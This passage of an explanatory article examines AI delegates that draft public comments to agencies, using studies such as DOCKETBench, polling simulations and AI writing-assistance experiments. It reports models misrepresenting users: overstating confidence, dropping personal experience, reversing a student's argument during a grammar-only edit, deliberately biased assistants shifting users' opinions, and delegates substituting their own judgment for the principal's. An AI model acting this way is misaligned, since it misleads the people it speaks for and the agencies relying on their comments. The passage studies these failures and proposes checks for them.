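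The board had some grounds for its answer. The county commissioners and the trustees of all three townships involved had opposed the project, and their votes were genuine. One of the townships, Cardington, had been neutral until a trustee changed his mind and the trustees voted 2 to 1 against the project. The board's staff then switched from supporting the permit to opposing it. The board might well have reached the same result without the false comments.

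But the board also described "strong, united opposition" among people in the area, and to support that claim it needed to know who had commented. The developer, Open Road Renewables, removed the duplicate, anonymous and unverifiable comments and found that nearly half of the remaining comments from nearby towns supported the project. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but the board could have done the same count and published it.

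Open Road Renewables planned to ask the board to reconsider. As of August 2026, Ohio regulators had done little to crack down on fake comments, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

### When the principal did agree

False attribution is therefore older than generative AI, but AI could make it worse because a company with a list of names can now easily vary the wording of every letter. Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, told the Los Angeles Times that AI was "the next step in digital astroturfing".

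Even so, a test for AI-written text would have been little help in these cases. In both California cases, the strongest evidence came from asking people whether they had sent the emails, and in Ohio it came from checking names and addresses. A perfect AI detector would have missed every fake comment that a person had written or copied by hand. It would also have flagged a comment that Dana's delegate wrote from her notes about the 7:45 bridge opening, even though she read and approved it before filing.

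Dana's delegate works for her, while the platforms in Clewis's case worked for clients who wanted as many emails as possible. If a campaign group supplies her delegate, the two cases are more alike, and the Coast Guard would have more reason to ask what she saw before the comment went out.

The cases can't show how often AI delegates act without permission. Reporters and prosecutors investigate comments when something seems wrong, and they have no reason to investigate when a person is happy with a delegate's comment. Even a reliable estimate of how many CiviClick emails were sent without permission would describe only one paid campaign, which may not have used AI.

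The Southern California check could also give the wrong result for a comment filed by a standing agent. If the Coast Guard asked Dana about a comment her agent had filed without showing her, she might honestly say she knew nothing about it. Staff would count that as a denial, just as they would if a marketing company had taken her name. They would learn more by also asking whether she had ever given anyone a general instruction to comment for her.

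## How closely AI-written comments match what people say

If Dana types only "support" and leaves the reasons to her delegate, the comment will mostly be what the model tends to write about proposed rules.

Spangher and colleagues used their collection of federal comments to test how closely AI-written text resembles what people write. Their test, DOCKETBench, compares the points AI models generate about a proposed rule with those people raised about it.

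### How DOCKETBench works

The test covers 558 dockets, each with 5 to 100 provisions and at least three claims that the researchers could link to a provision. A provision is a single requirement, permission or exception in the proposed rule. A language model extracted 43,371 distinct claims from 13,824 comments, with near-identical comments counted once.

For example, the American Civil Liberties Union objected when the Department of Homeland Security proposed exempting a set of records on insider threats from parts of the Privacy Act. The software split the group's comment into five claims, including one that employees might be unable to see or correct their own records.

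The researchers then gave the provisions to five models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the basic prompt, they asked what comments the public was likely to submit and told the model to list as many separate claims as real commenters would likely make. In other versions, they told the model to write as a particular kind of commenter, showed it two real comments first, or gave it facts taken from comments in other dockets. They also used a separate prompt to get a full comment in paragraphs, so that they could compare framing and style.

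For each AI claim, software found the three human claims closest in meaning. GPT-4o-mini then labeled each pair "same", "related", "different" or "opposing", and only "same" counted as a match. If a person wrote that a 30-day deadline is too short for small manufacturers, an AI claim making the same point in other words would match, but one asking the agency to define the deadline more clearly would not.

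Because an AI system judged the AI text, the accuracy of its labels matters. A person who couldn't see the labels judged 52 pairs and agreed with the AI on 87% of them. Spangher and colleagues also checked eleven labeling steps by hand, but they describe this check inconsistently. They refer to 50 labels per step in the main text, but in the appendix they describe one person checking about ten per step while able to see the model's answer.

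### Precision and recall

Suppose an AI model makes ten claims about the bridge proposal and people make eight. If two of the AI's claims match claims people made, its **precision**, the share of its claims that people also made, is 2/10, or 20%. If three of the people's claims match the AI's, its **recall**, the share of people's claims that it also made, is 3/8, or 37.5%. Two AI claims can match three human ones because one AI claim, such as that the 7:45 opening delays commuters, may match two claims that different people made.

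A model can raise its recall by writing more. If it lists everything anyone might say about a drawbridge, it will include all eight human claims, but most of the list may be things nobody said.

GPT-5-mini's results were close to those in the example. The table shows each model's results with the basic prompt and with its output combined across seven stakeholder personas, each a short description of a type of commenter to imitate.

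| Model | Precision, basic prompt | Recall, basic prompt | Precision, personas | Recall, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.5% | 27.0% | 21.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.6% | 40.4% | 19.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 37.8% | 20.3% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 33.3% | 32.5% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 35.1% | not listed | not listed |

Recall is hard to compare across dockets because GPT-5-mini typically wrote about 46 claims whether people had made three claims or 12,857. Each AI claim had only three candidate matches, so 46 claims can match at most 138 human claims, and recall in the largest dockets must be very low.

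### Familiar topics, different points

Most of the unmatched claims were about things that people had also discussed. Of GPT-5-mini's 26,139 claims, about 17% made the same point as a human claim and another 7% took the opposite side of one. About 61% were on a topic people had raised but made a point nobody had made, and 15% resembled no human claim at all. (The 17% is lower than the precision in the table because the table averages across dockets.)

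The models matched people much better on framing and style. People also used 65% to 82% of the models' ways of arguing and writing, such as appealing to what Congress intended or citing market trends. Spangher and colleagues conclude that models can sound like real commenters without making the same points.

That seems right, but the two sets of figures exaggerate the difference. The researchers sorted human framings into about 25 broad groups per docket, such as "economic appeal", and compared every AI framing with all of them. A claim had to match one of three specific statements, which is much harder.

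The models also addressed 78% to 99% of a docket's provisions, while human commenters together addressed 46%. People tend to write about the part of a rule that affects them, as Dana would write about one opening of one bridge.

*Argument Collapse* (2026) found a similar pattern in essays on contested public questions. When models received only the question, they kept repeating the same main argument. Prompts designed for more variety recovered some additional human arguments but rarely the more distinctive ones. They also produced arguments that no human writer had raised.

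An argument nobody raised may still be a good one, and an agency that reads comments for information might welcome it.

It's also unclear how low a precision of 20% is, because Spangher and colleagues do not report the same measure for people. They could have taken one real comment out of each docket and measured the share of its claims that appeared in the others. People might not score very highly either, since half of the provisions that drew any comments drew no more than two. The models would look fairly ordinary if a typical person scored 25%, but poor if the figure were 60%.

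### Fewer objections and less experience

GPT-5-mini's claims differed from people's in the requests they contained as well as the points they made. This table compares its claims under the basic prompt with the human claims.

| Share of claims that... | GPT-5-mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| ask the agency to modify the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| oppose it | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| support it | 2.2% | 12.2% |
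| make a procedural argument | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| argue from values such as fairness | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| argue from experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

A typical procedural claim was that a provision was unclear or omitted details about how it would work. Such claims are easy to make about almost any rule and commit the writer to very little. If many people let a model fill in their comments, an agency could receive many requests for clarification and underestimate how many people oppose the rule.

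Part of the difference probably comes from the prompt, which called for "a concrete point about a specific provision", with references to particular requirements and thresholds. That encourages suggested edits more than flat rejection. A delegate told that its principal opposes the rule would surely oppose it more than 5% of the time. A model also assigned the labels behind this table, and according to the appendix, nobody had yet checked the labels for direction and type of argument by hand. Moderate labeling errors would not remove gaps this large, but they could change the exact percentages.

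The full comments contain plenty of invented experience, despite the low figure for experience. Asked to write as a member of the public about a 2018 renewable fuel standard, GPT-5 wrote as a small-business owner in the Midwest with a fleet of delivery vehicles. GPT-5-mini, asked to write as an individual affected by the rule, described friends and cousins who took second jobs or left town after a biodiesel plant cut shifts.

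The researchers had asked the models to role-play in this way, but the results still show how convincing an invented life can look.

AI-written comments also differ from human ones in how often they cite statutes. Under the basic prompt, 1% of AI claims cited a statute, compared with 15.9% of human claims. A prompt that required legal support raised the AI figure to 85.8%, but Spangher and colleagues think the model probably made up many of those citations. When they supplied evidence from real comments instead, 26.4% of AI claims cited a statute.

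### Whose positions the models favored

To see whose positions the models favored, the researchers compared AI and human claims about the same issue and calculated how often they took the same side. With the basic prompt, GPT-5-mini's claims agreed with those of government commenters (public bodies such as state agencies, not the agency that proposed the rule) 65% of the time and with those of labor unions 48% of the time. Across the five models, each with and without personas, agreement was highest with government commenters in eight of ten cases and lowest with unions in eight of ten.

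The appendix does include a human comparison for this measure. Randomly chosen commenters agreed with others in their docket 75% of the time, while the models' overall agreement ranged from 43% to 66% with the basic prompt. The models' rates were lower partly because they sometimes argued both sides. For 18% of the human claims on which a model took a side, the same run included both an agreeing and an opposing claim.

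About half of the gap for unions is explained by their focus on safety. Three quarters of union claims were about safety, compared with only 6% of AI claims, and the models agreed with commenters less often on that subject. Other people disagree with unions too. According to the main text, models do so even more than human commenters, but according to the appendix, they probably don't. Only six pairs were available for comparing other commenters with unions within the same docket, which is too few to settle the question.

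When Spangher and colleagues counted whose claims the models had reproduced, every group's share, including unions', was within about 4% of what a random draw from the docket's commenters would give. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that models "rarely say what labor unions, advocates or individuals said". It would be more accurate to say that the models missed most of what every group said, and that when they did address a union's point, they were more likely to take the other side.

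GPT-4o-mini's "opposing" labels are another weak point. Four other AI judges checked a sample of the same pairs and confirmed only 18% to 33% of those labels, mostly changing them to "related". Two more judges labelled all the pairs and also found the lowest agreement with unions, so that pattern doesn't depend on a single judge. But they ranked the models differently, so the test gives little reason to prefer one model to another on this measure.

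### What personas changed

A simple remedy would be to tell the model whom to write for. The seven personas covered industry, labor, advocacy groups, experts, government, law firms and individuals. Each described what that kind of commenter usually cares about, and the one for individuals also included an instruction to write in the first person about direct experience.

With personas, recall rose by 12 to 27 percentage points, but precision rose by no more than 2.2 points. Each model ran once for each persona, and four of the five produced three to six times as many claims in total. GPT-5-mini, for example, went from an average of 47 claims per docket to 151, so it covered more of what people had said. The exception, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote about half as many claims as before, yet its recall still rose by 12 points, so personas may also have added some useful variety.

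The personas did little to make a model reproduce the claims of the group it was imitating. Claims the model wrote as a given group matched that group's real claims 4% to 15% more often than chance, and other groups' claims 3% to 7% more often. The personas did change which side the model took. GPT-5 agreed with union claims 76% of the time when writing as a government agency, but only 51% of the time when writing as an individual.

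Spangher and colleagues conclude that "the missing ingredient is information, not instruction". They cite GPT-5, whose precision rose from 18.1% to 24.7% when it received facts from other comments, a bigger gain than any persona produced. The evidence is thin, because GPT-5's recall fell from 37.8% to 28.6% at the same time and GPT-5-mini's precision rose by less than two points. But the idea is plausible, since instructing a model to write as a nurse doesn't give it the information that Dana's problem is the 7:45 opening.

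This is also why a precision of 20% is not an error rate for AI delegates. The models in DOCKETBench had no instructions from a real person and were predicting what strangers would say, while a delegate with Dana's notes only has to say what Dana has told it. The test is most relevant to a delegate whose principal tells it almost nothing, though even the word "support" is more guidance than the basic prompt contained.

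The models are also old. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) trained 85 language models of different sizes and found that more computing power improved performance on most tasks that involve simulating opinions and behavior, especially for populations that appear often in English on the web. This suggests that newer models would do better, though GPT-5 had lower precision than the smaller GPT-5-mini in DOCKETBench.

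### Newer models and opinion polls

Polls can be used to test newer models because they show what groups of people think. Answering a poll is easier than writing a comment, since the model chooses among fixed options instead of coming up with the point itself. But a standing agent makes a similar guess when it infers its principal's position from her job, age and politics.

In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on polls taken in October and November 2026, after all the models had finished training. They measured a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose combined answers would be equally accurate on average, *r* = *V*/*G*. Here *V* is the average variance of one person's answer and *G* is the model's average squared error, both added up over the answer options.

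If a group splits 60–40 on a question, *V* is 0.48. If a model is typically off by 9.4 percentage points on each option, *G* is 2 × 0.094², or about 0.0177, and the model is worth about 27 people. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, got that score when it estimated the views of groups such as women, younger voters or supporters of a party in a weekly American poll. Its score rose to 163 when the prompt also included the real result for the whole population, which would mean an error of about 4 points on the same question.

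Every prompt named the group, and the large improvement came from adding a fact about the poll, which supports the idea that information matters more than instruction. Adding real answers to other questions in the same survey also helped. With ten of these answers in the prompt, Claude Fable 5.2 went from being worth 31 people to being worth 45 on questions about the whole population.

Asking more models hardly helped, because they made many of the same mistakes. On older surveys, all 16 together were about as informative as asking 25 people, compared with 23 for the best model alone. When the best model was off by more than five points, the second-best was off in the same direction 93% of the time. A second AI system's agreement with a first one's guess about public opinion may therefore add little evidence.

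### Conflicting evidence on groups

Other recent studies are much less encouraging. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, created detailed profiles of 640 fictional Koreans and had six models, including the recent GPT-6 Sol, answer eight policy questions as those people. The models' overall results differed from real national surveys by 23 to 31 points. All of GPT-6 Sol's fictional Koreans preferred flexible working hours to higher parental-leave benefits, compared with only 61% of real respondents.

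The differences between groups of fictional people were also often wrong. Of 110 comparisons between groups, such as older and younger people, GPT-6 Sol correctly identified which group was more in favor of a position in 49 and reversed the order in 51. The other ten were ties.

This seems to contradict Bang and colleagues, whose best models estimated group differences well enough to improve greatly on the overall poll result. Differences in method may explain some of the conflict. Bang and colleagues asked for percentages directly, while Jang and colleagues had each fictional person choose an answer and then counted the choices. The groups also differed. The American poll reported results by party, ideology and past vote, which often divide people sharply, while the Korean surveys used traits such as sex, age and education.

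A second test in the Korean study fits this explanation. It used the profiles, including party affiliation, of real people surveyed in 2017 about whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. When two groups clearly differed, the models usually identified which was more favorable, but their estimates for each group were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

But the country can't be the whole explanation. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a language model with American survey data and found that replacing a person's entire demographic identity changed the model's answers by less than 2% of their error. Even that small change didn't reliably move the answers toward the real group's views, and the model used race-based attributes least well.

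Many models also make the members of a group too similar. In the Korean study, two of GPT-6 Sol's fictional people with the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real people. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that simulated samples kept only about 24% of the spread of opinion in the World Values Survey. According to *Mind the Gaps* (2026), Wang and colleagues call this "flattening". They also found that a model asked to speak as a member of a group often repeats what outsiders think of the group.

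Models can also make groups look less uniform than they are. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found this error for ideological groups, especially liberals, with one of the two methods it tested. Models may also do worse with views far from the center. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), a model predicted the votes of the centrist Renew group best and sometimes got the official position of groups on the political fringes wrong.

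Training on real answers can reduce these errors. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that, in a 2025 study, training models on survey data brought their answers 38% to 54% closer to those of real groups than prompting alone did. However, a delegate couldn't infer what one member thinks from even a perfect estimate for the group. If 70% of the nurses who drive over the Royal Park Bridge want the 7:45 opening moved, a delegate that assumes they all do will misstate the views of the other 30%.

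## Whether an AI delegate can convey one person's views

If Dana, a nurse, has told her delegate her views, it doesn't have to guess what nurses in general want, but it can still misrepresent her in roughly four ways.

An AI delegate can fill gaps with its own defaults, as when Dana types "support" and the draft mentions ambulances and air quality. It can drop what is unusual about her, such as her problem with one opening. It can state her view more or less strongly than she holds it, so that "I'd prefer 7:30" becomes "7:45 is unacceptable". Or it can change her mind during drafting, so that she files an argument that hadn't occurred to her that morning.

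Researchers have studied all four, though mostly with survey questions, short essays and online discussions instead of comments to an agency.

### Guessing what someone didn't say

A standing agent has the most gaps to fill. The best evidence on how well a model can fill them comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024). They have since updated their results with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spent about two hours talking to each of 1,052 American adults, who also filled in surveys, about their lives and opinions. The model then tried to reproduce each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey.

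| What the prediction used | Answers that matched the person's |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The 2024 study's main finding therefore still holds: interviews give a model much more information about a person than demographics do. But a short profile was almost useless. An agent given only Dana's age, job and party might do about as well by assuming she agrees with the majority.

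A "digital twin" is a model set up to answer as a particular person. Researchers often divide its accuracy by the person's own consistency over time. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a score of 0.88 on this scale for twins of 2,058 Americans. That score is less impressive than it sounds, because always giving the most common answer would score 0.75 in Park and colleagues' data.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found no benefit from detailed personal data. On a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, twins built on this data scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins built on demographics alone and 0.629 for random answers. The likely reason is that these questions were less closely related to the data the twins had about each person. Park and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since interviews and surveys helped with politics, religion and family but not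 with choices in games played for money. An agent with access to years of Dana's messages about politics may still have no information about her views on a drawbridge.

A delegate can be accurate on average but less accurate for some people. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that estimates of citizens' preferences could improve overall while accuracy still varied from one citizen to another.

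To reduce errors, an agent can ask the person when it is unsure. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested an AI twin that answered survey questions for online workers only when its confidence was above 75%. It answered 51.1% of the questions and passed the rest to the person. Its answers were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale, which is close but could still record a mild supporter as neutral.

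Habermolt, a public website where AI agents join policy discussions for their users, already has something similar to a standing agent. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It can then write opinions on new topics without asking, or interview the user about the topic first. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means practically the same. The 766 opinions agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, and the 33 that followed a topic interview averaged 0.649. Longer notes about the user didn't make an opinion more distinctive.

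Similar opinions may still be faithful, because the users may agree. Thirty-three is also a small number, and people who sit through an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with. But in one discussion 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is", and it is hard to believe that 36 people would all have started that way.

### Losing the personal part

Even when a person has written everything down, a model may remove what makes it theirs. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, each with an expert's feedback. It compared the students' own revisions with revisions by three AI models. The students made small changes of many kinds, while the models made larger ones that tended to move all the essays in the same direction. Even when asked for minimal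 edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and replaced personal stories with general statements. In Dana's comment, "the bridge made me late twice last week" could become "commuters may experience delays", and the agency would lose her firsthand evidence.

One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages. It also dropped "perhaps" and added that America would be unready only until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The model also had an expert's feedback, which may have encouraged it to change more than the grammar. Still, it reversed the student's reasoning during a task that seemed to be the least objectionable kind of AI help.

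Training a model on what people have written can help it keep a distinctive point. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used records from 2,290 people in Britain who had discussed political questions in small groups. In each group, an AI mediator drafted a joint statement and the participants criticized it. The researchers trained models to write these criticisms in the participants' place.

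One participant supported a wealth tax but warned that rich people would leave if it was too severe. Without the training, the larger of two models produced a response doubting that the tax would help at all. After training, its response supported the tax and kept the warning, while the smaller model produced only bland agreement. This is a single example, and the overall results relied on AI judges. Nobody asked the participants whether the models had represented them, and Jarrett and colleagues said they were not advocating using such models to replace people in real decisions.

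They also proposed that a good representative is, roughly, one that leaves people as satisfied with the group's final decision as if they had taken part themselves. This definition is too lenient for public comments, because a delegate that misstated Dana's view would count as faithful if the Coast Guard would have ignored her anyway. When the researchers replaced only one person's criticism, the final statement changed little with any of the models, probably because the mediator tended to ignore outliers.

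### Too strong or too weak

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of AI-assisted political writing. In the main experiment, 1,501 British adults each gave their opinion on three political proposals. For each one, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the person's own paragraph, and the person edited it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 readers, who didn't know that AI was involved, rated both versions.

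With AI, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, 7.8 points more confident, 9.6 points more optimistic and 3.7 points less angry. These differences are modest, but they wouldn't cancel out over thousands of comments because they mostly go in the same direction. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded unusually unsure seemed about 18 points more confident with AI, compared with fewer than 3 points for those who already sounded very sure.

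Giving the model a list of reasons hardly reduced the average change across 20 measures, which was 10.2 points with the list and 10.5 with only the rating. The average change fell to about 5 or 6 points when the model had a full paragraph to rework. This is discouraging because Dana's notes are much like a list of reasons, but many of the measures concerned impressions such as friendliness and clarity. Her notes would probably do more to keep the facts right than the tone.

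Röttger and colleagues compared the AI text with what people had written, which may differ from what they thought. For example, someone who writes awkwardly may be surer than she sounds. In 52% of the cases where writers preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. But most writers said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme.

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to an AI model. Among those who had it write much of the essay, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than in the group without AI. People who used it mainly for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without it. Participants chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions from the start.

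The two results may be compatible. In the British study the models always had the writer's position, while a heavy user in the American study could ask for an essay without taking a side. Perhaps models overstate a position they are given and hedge when they have none. The models in DOCKETBench, which had no principal, also produced far more comments requesting changes than comments opposing a rule.

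In a later experiment with 769 writers, Röttger and colleagues found that telling the model to preserve the writer's position reduced the added extremity only from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could easily be chance. In a more elaborate method, the model wrote several drafts, and software trained on readers' ratings chose the one that seemed closest to the writer's own position. This reduced the added extremity to 3.4 points, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. Writers had liked seeming clear and confident, and the chosen drafts made them seem less so. A company that sells comment-writing software would therefore have a commercial reason not to use the more faithful method.

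### Changing the person's mind

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly set up to favor one side. People whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and suggestions critical of social media had a similar effect in the other direction.

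Participants' opinions also shifted. After the writing task, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those without an assistant. Laziness explains only part of this, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. The survey came right after the task, so it doesn't show whether the change lasted.

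GPT-3 is old, but the result has held up. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a 2026 follow-up with more than 2,500 people, on questions such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. People who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point toward the AI's side on a five-point scale. Those who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted, and a warning that the AI could make mistakes didn't prevent the effect.

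In both studies, the researchers deliberately biased the AI. Dana's own delegate might not push her toward either side of a bridge rule, but a delegate supplied by a group campaigning for hourly openings easily could.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by replaying writing sessions with 19 participants and analyzing the logs of 1,291 sessions. Writers often read a suggestion before working out their own idea, then built on the suggestion. Topics from the suggestions appeared in the finished essays even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the result. Mor Naaman, who worked on this study and the 2026 follow-up, told Science News that he now writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI. A delegate could likewise ask for Dana's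 view before showing her anything.

A delegate can change a person's mind and still convey her views faithfully. If the delegate tells Dana that boats need access too, and she decides to ask for less, the comment still says what she thinks. Discussion with other people changes minds as well. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 Americans divided a budget among four priorities on topics in AI policy. Their own preferred budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined a discussion with AI agents themselves, and by 13.9 points when an agent interviewed them and spoke for them. Some of this is probably ordinary inconsistency, since few people would divide a budget exactly the same way twice.

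It matters more who chose the arguments and whether Dana could tell. An agency that treats comments as a measure of public opinion may also be misled if thousands of people draft with the same model and come to accept the argument it suggests most often. Even if every comment is sincere, together they may exaggerate how many people held that view beforehand.

### Whether approval is enough

Having Dana read and approve the draft is the obvious safeguard. Her approval establishes that she authorized the comment, but there is only weak evidence that it ensures the comment accurately conveys her views.

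Röttger and colleagues asked writers to edit each AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in small ways, and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. In another experiment, with 669 writers, some saw a warning that AI tends to change how writers come across, for example by making their opinions seem more extreme. The warning had no reliable effect on how often they edited or which version they preferred. The participants were paid and wrote about topics they hadn't chosen. Someone whose commute depends on the rule may read more carefully, though she has little reason to if she can file the comment at once with a button.

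People rarely correct a delegate afterwards either. Habermolt's users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written. Every week the site also emails them the recent action by their agent that an AI judge considers most likely to misrepresent them. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the site, only eight had revised one. Many of the others probably never checked what their agent had submitted, though some may have been satisfied with it.

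Anthis and colleagues report more encouraging results. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately and hadn't said anything they wouldn't have said. The researchers had told the agents never to attribute to people a view they hadn't expressed. Participants still preferred to speak for themselves, rating their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10, compared with 6.9 when an agent spoke for them. One wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." The task left less room for mistakes than a public comment would, because the agent mostly had to argue for a division of money among four given priorities.

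Approval is best at catching plain errors. Dana will probably notice if the draft gets her shift wrong. She is less likely to notice that it sounds a little angrier than she is, or that it leaves out something she forgot to mention. Approval may also become a weaker check as delegates improve. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* warns that citizens who trust their digital twins may care less about understanding what they are voting for.

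People have long put their names to words they didn't write, so an AI delegate can be compared with a lawyer or a form letter. A lawyer adds arguments the client never thought of, in language the client would never use, and hardly anyone calls that unfaithful. The client sets the goal, and the lawyer has a professional duty to serve it and can be disciplined for ignoring it. The agency also knows that a lawyer wrote the comment. Someone who signs a form letter also adopts a stranger's words, but officials can see that thousands of people signed the same text and won't read much into its phrasing.

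An AI delegate is most like a ghostwriter, because the audience takes the words as the speaker's own. But a politician expects questions about a ghostwritten speech and so has a good reason to read it first, while nobody is likely to question Dana about her bridge comment. An AI delegate's comment can therefore look as personal as a ghostwritten speech even if the person who signs it gives it no more attention than they would give a form letter.

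Political theorists distinguish between delegates and trustees. As *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) explains, a delegate tries to act as the people it represents would, while a trustee follows its own judgment about what is best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in a speech to the voters of Bristol in 1774. If Dana's software replaces her request with one that is more likely to succeed, it is acting as a trustee. A good lawyer might suggest the same change but would ask her first. The agents in Anthis and colleagues' study had some of a trustee's freedom, since they could adjust the position they argued for if someone disproved the reasons given by the person they represented.

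### Four ways to check

Platforms and agencies could check directly whether a delegate's comment misrepresents the person's views, instead of relying on a single click. The table shows how far each method has been tried in the research described here.

| Check | Status |
|---|---|
| Keep the principal's instructions and compare the comment with them | Tried in part: Habermolt's AI judge compares an agent's actions with its notes about the user |
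| Ask the principal to approve each claim separately | Only proposed; Röttger and colleagues had people approve whole paragraphs |
| Reverse the principal's stated view and see whether the draft changes | Only proposed |
| Interview a sample of principals | Only proposed; Anthis and colleagues used a questionnaire |

**Keeping the instructions.** If the platform saves Dana's notes, software or staff can check each claim against them and would see at once that the ambulances aren't there. The notes can't show whether she agrees with something the delegate added. They also help little if her instruction was one word, or if she gave it months before the proposal existed. Because notes can contain private information, a platform might keep them and show them to an agency only with her permission.

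Approving claims one by one makes Dana decide about each point, so she is less likely to miss a bad claim because the paragraph reads well. She could still click "yes" ten times without reading. To check, the platform could add a claim that contradicts her notes, such as a shift that starts at 9:00, and see whether she rejects it. It would have to remove that claim before filing. It should also ask her what is missing, because approving or rejecting the listed claims doesn't let her add one that was left out.

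To test whether the delegate is following Dana's view, the platform can run it again with "oppose" in place of "support". If the new draft argues much the same thing, the delegate isn't following her view. This test would have caught the assistant in the 2023 experiment, which the researchers had designed to keep pushing its side even when the writer argued the opposite. But an ordinary chatbot would pass easily by inventing new reasons, none of them Dana's. Changing a detail would reveal more. If her notes say 8:15 instead of 7:45, the complaint in the draft should change too. The test costs little and takes none of Dana's time, but an agency couldn't run it without access to the delegate.

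**Interviewing a sample.** An auditor picks commenters at random and asks what they think about the rule before showing them their comments, because the comments might change their answers. This is the best of the four checks for finding important omissions, and it works for standing agents, but it is expensive. If 20 of 100 people interviewed rejected a claim in their comment, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all commenters who would do so would be about 13% to 29%. That assumes nearly everyone agrees to talk, which was far from true in the Southern California air district's check.

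The auditor would also need a baseline, because people's own answers vary. Park and colleagues' participants gave the same survey answer two weeks later only 79.5% of the time, so even a perfect delegate would sometimes seem to have got its principal wrong. Interviewing people who wrote their own comments would show how often to expect a person's answers to differ from their comment.

### Ten claims from one draft

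Suppose Dana gives her delegate five points and it writes a draft with ten claims. The platform asks her about each.

| Claim in the draft | Where it came from | Dana's answer |
|---|---|---|
| She is a nurse who drives over the Royal Park Bridge | Dana | Yes |
| Her shift starts at 8:00 | Dana | Yes |
| The 7:45 opening made her late twice last week | Dana | Yes |
| She supports fewer rush-hour openings | Dana | Yes |
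| The 7:45 opening should move to 7:30 | Dana | Yes |
| Boats would still get just as many openings | Delegate | Yes |
| Other people who start work at 8:00 have the same problem | Delegate | Yes |
| Bridge openings delay ambulances | Delegate | Unsure |
| Waiting cars waste a lot of fuel | Delegate | Unsure |
| The bridge should open at most once an hour all day | Delegate | No |

She endorses seven of the ten claims, so the draft scores 70%, with 20% undecided and 10% rejected. If she later accepts both undecided claims, the score will rise to 90%. Counting each "unsure" as half a yes would give 80%, but that would hide that she hasn't made up her mind.

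The delegate should delete the rejected claim whatever the score is. In this case, the claim would have had Dana ask for something she doesn't want and the Coast Guard has already refused. The delegate should also delete the two undecided claims unless she looks into them and decides she agrees. She could also replace one with a question about whether the Coast Guard has checked the effect on ambulances. The delegate should then show her the whole text again, since a model may alter claims she has already approved when it rewrites a comment. If the comment has already been submitted, she should send a correction before the deadline.

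Dana first came across two of the claims she endorsed when she read her delegate's draft. An agency looking for information can use these claims like any others. An agency that wants to know what people were already thinking might reasonably give them less weight, but it could do so only if the platform marked them as the delegate's additions.

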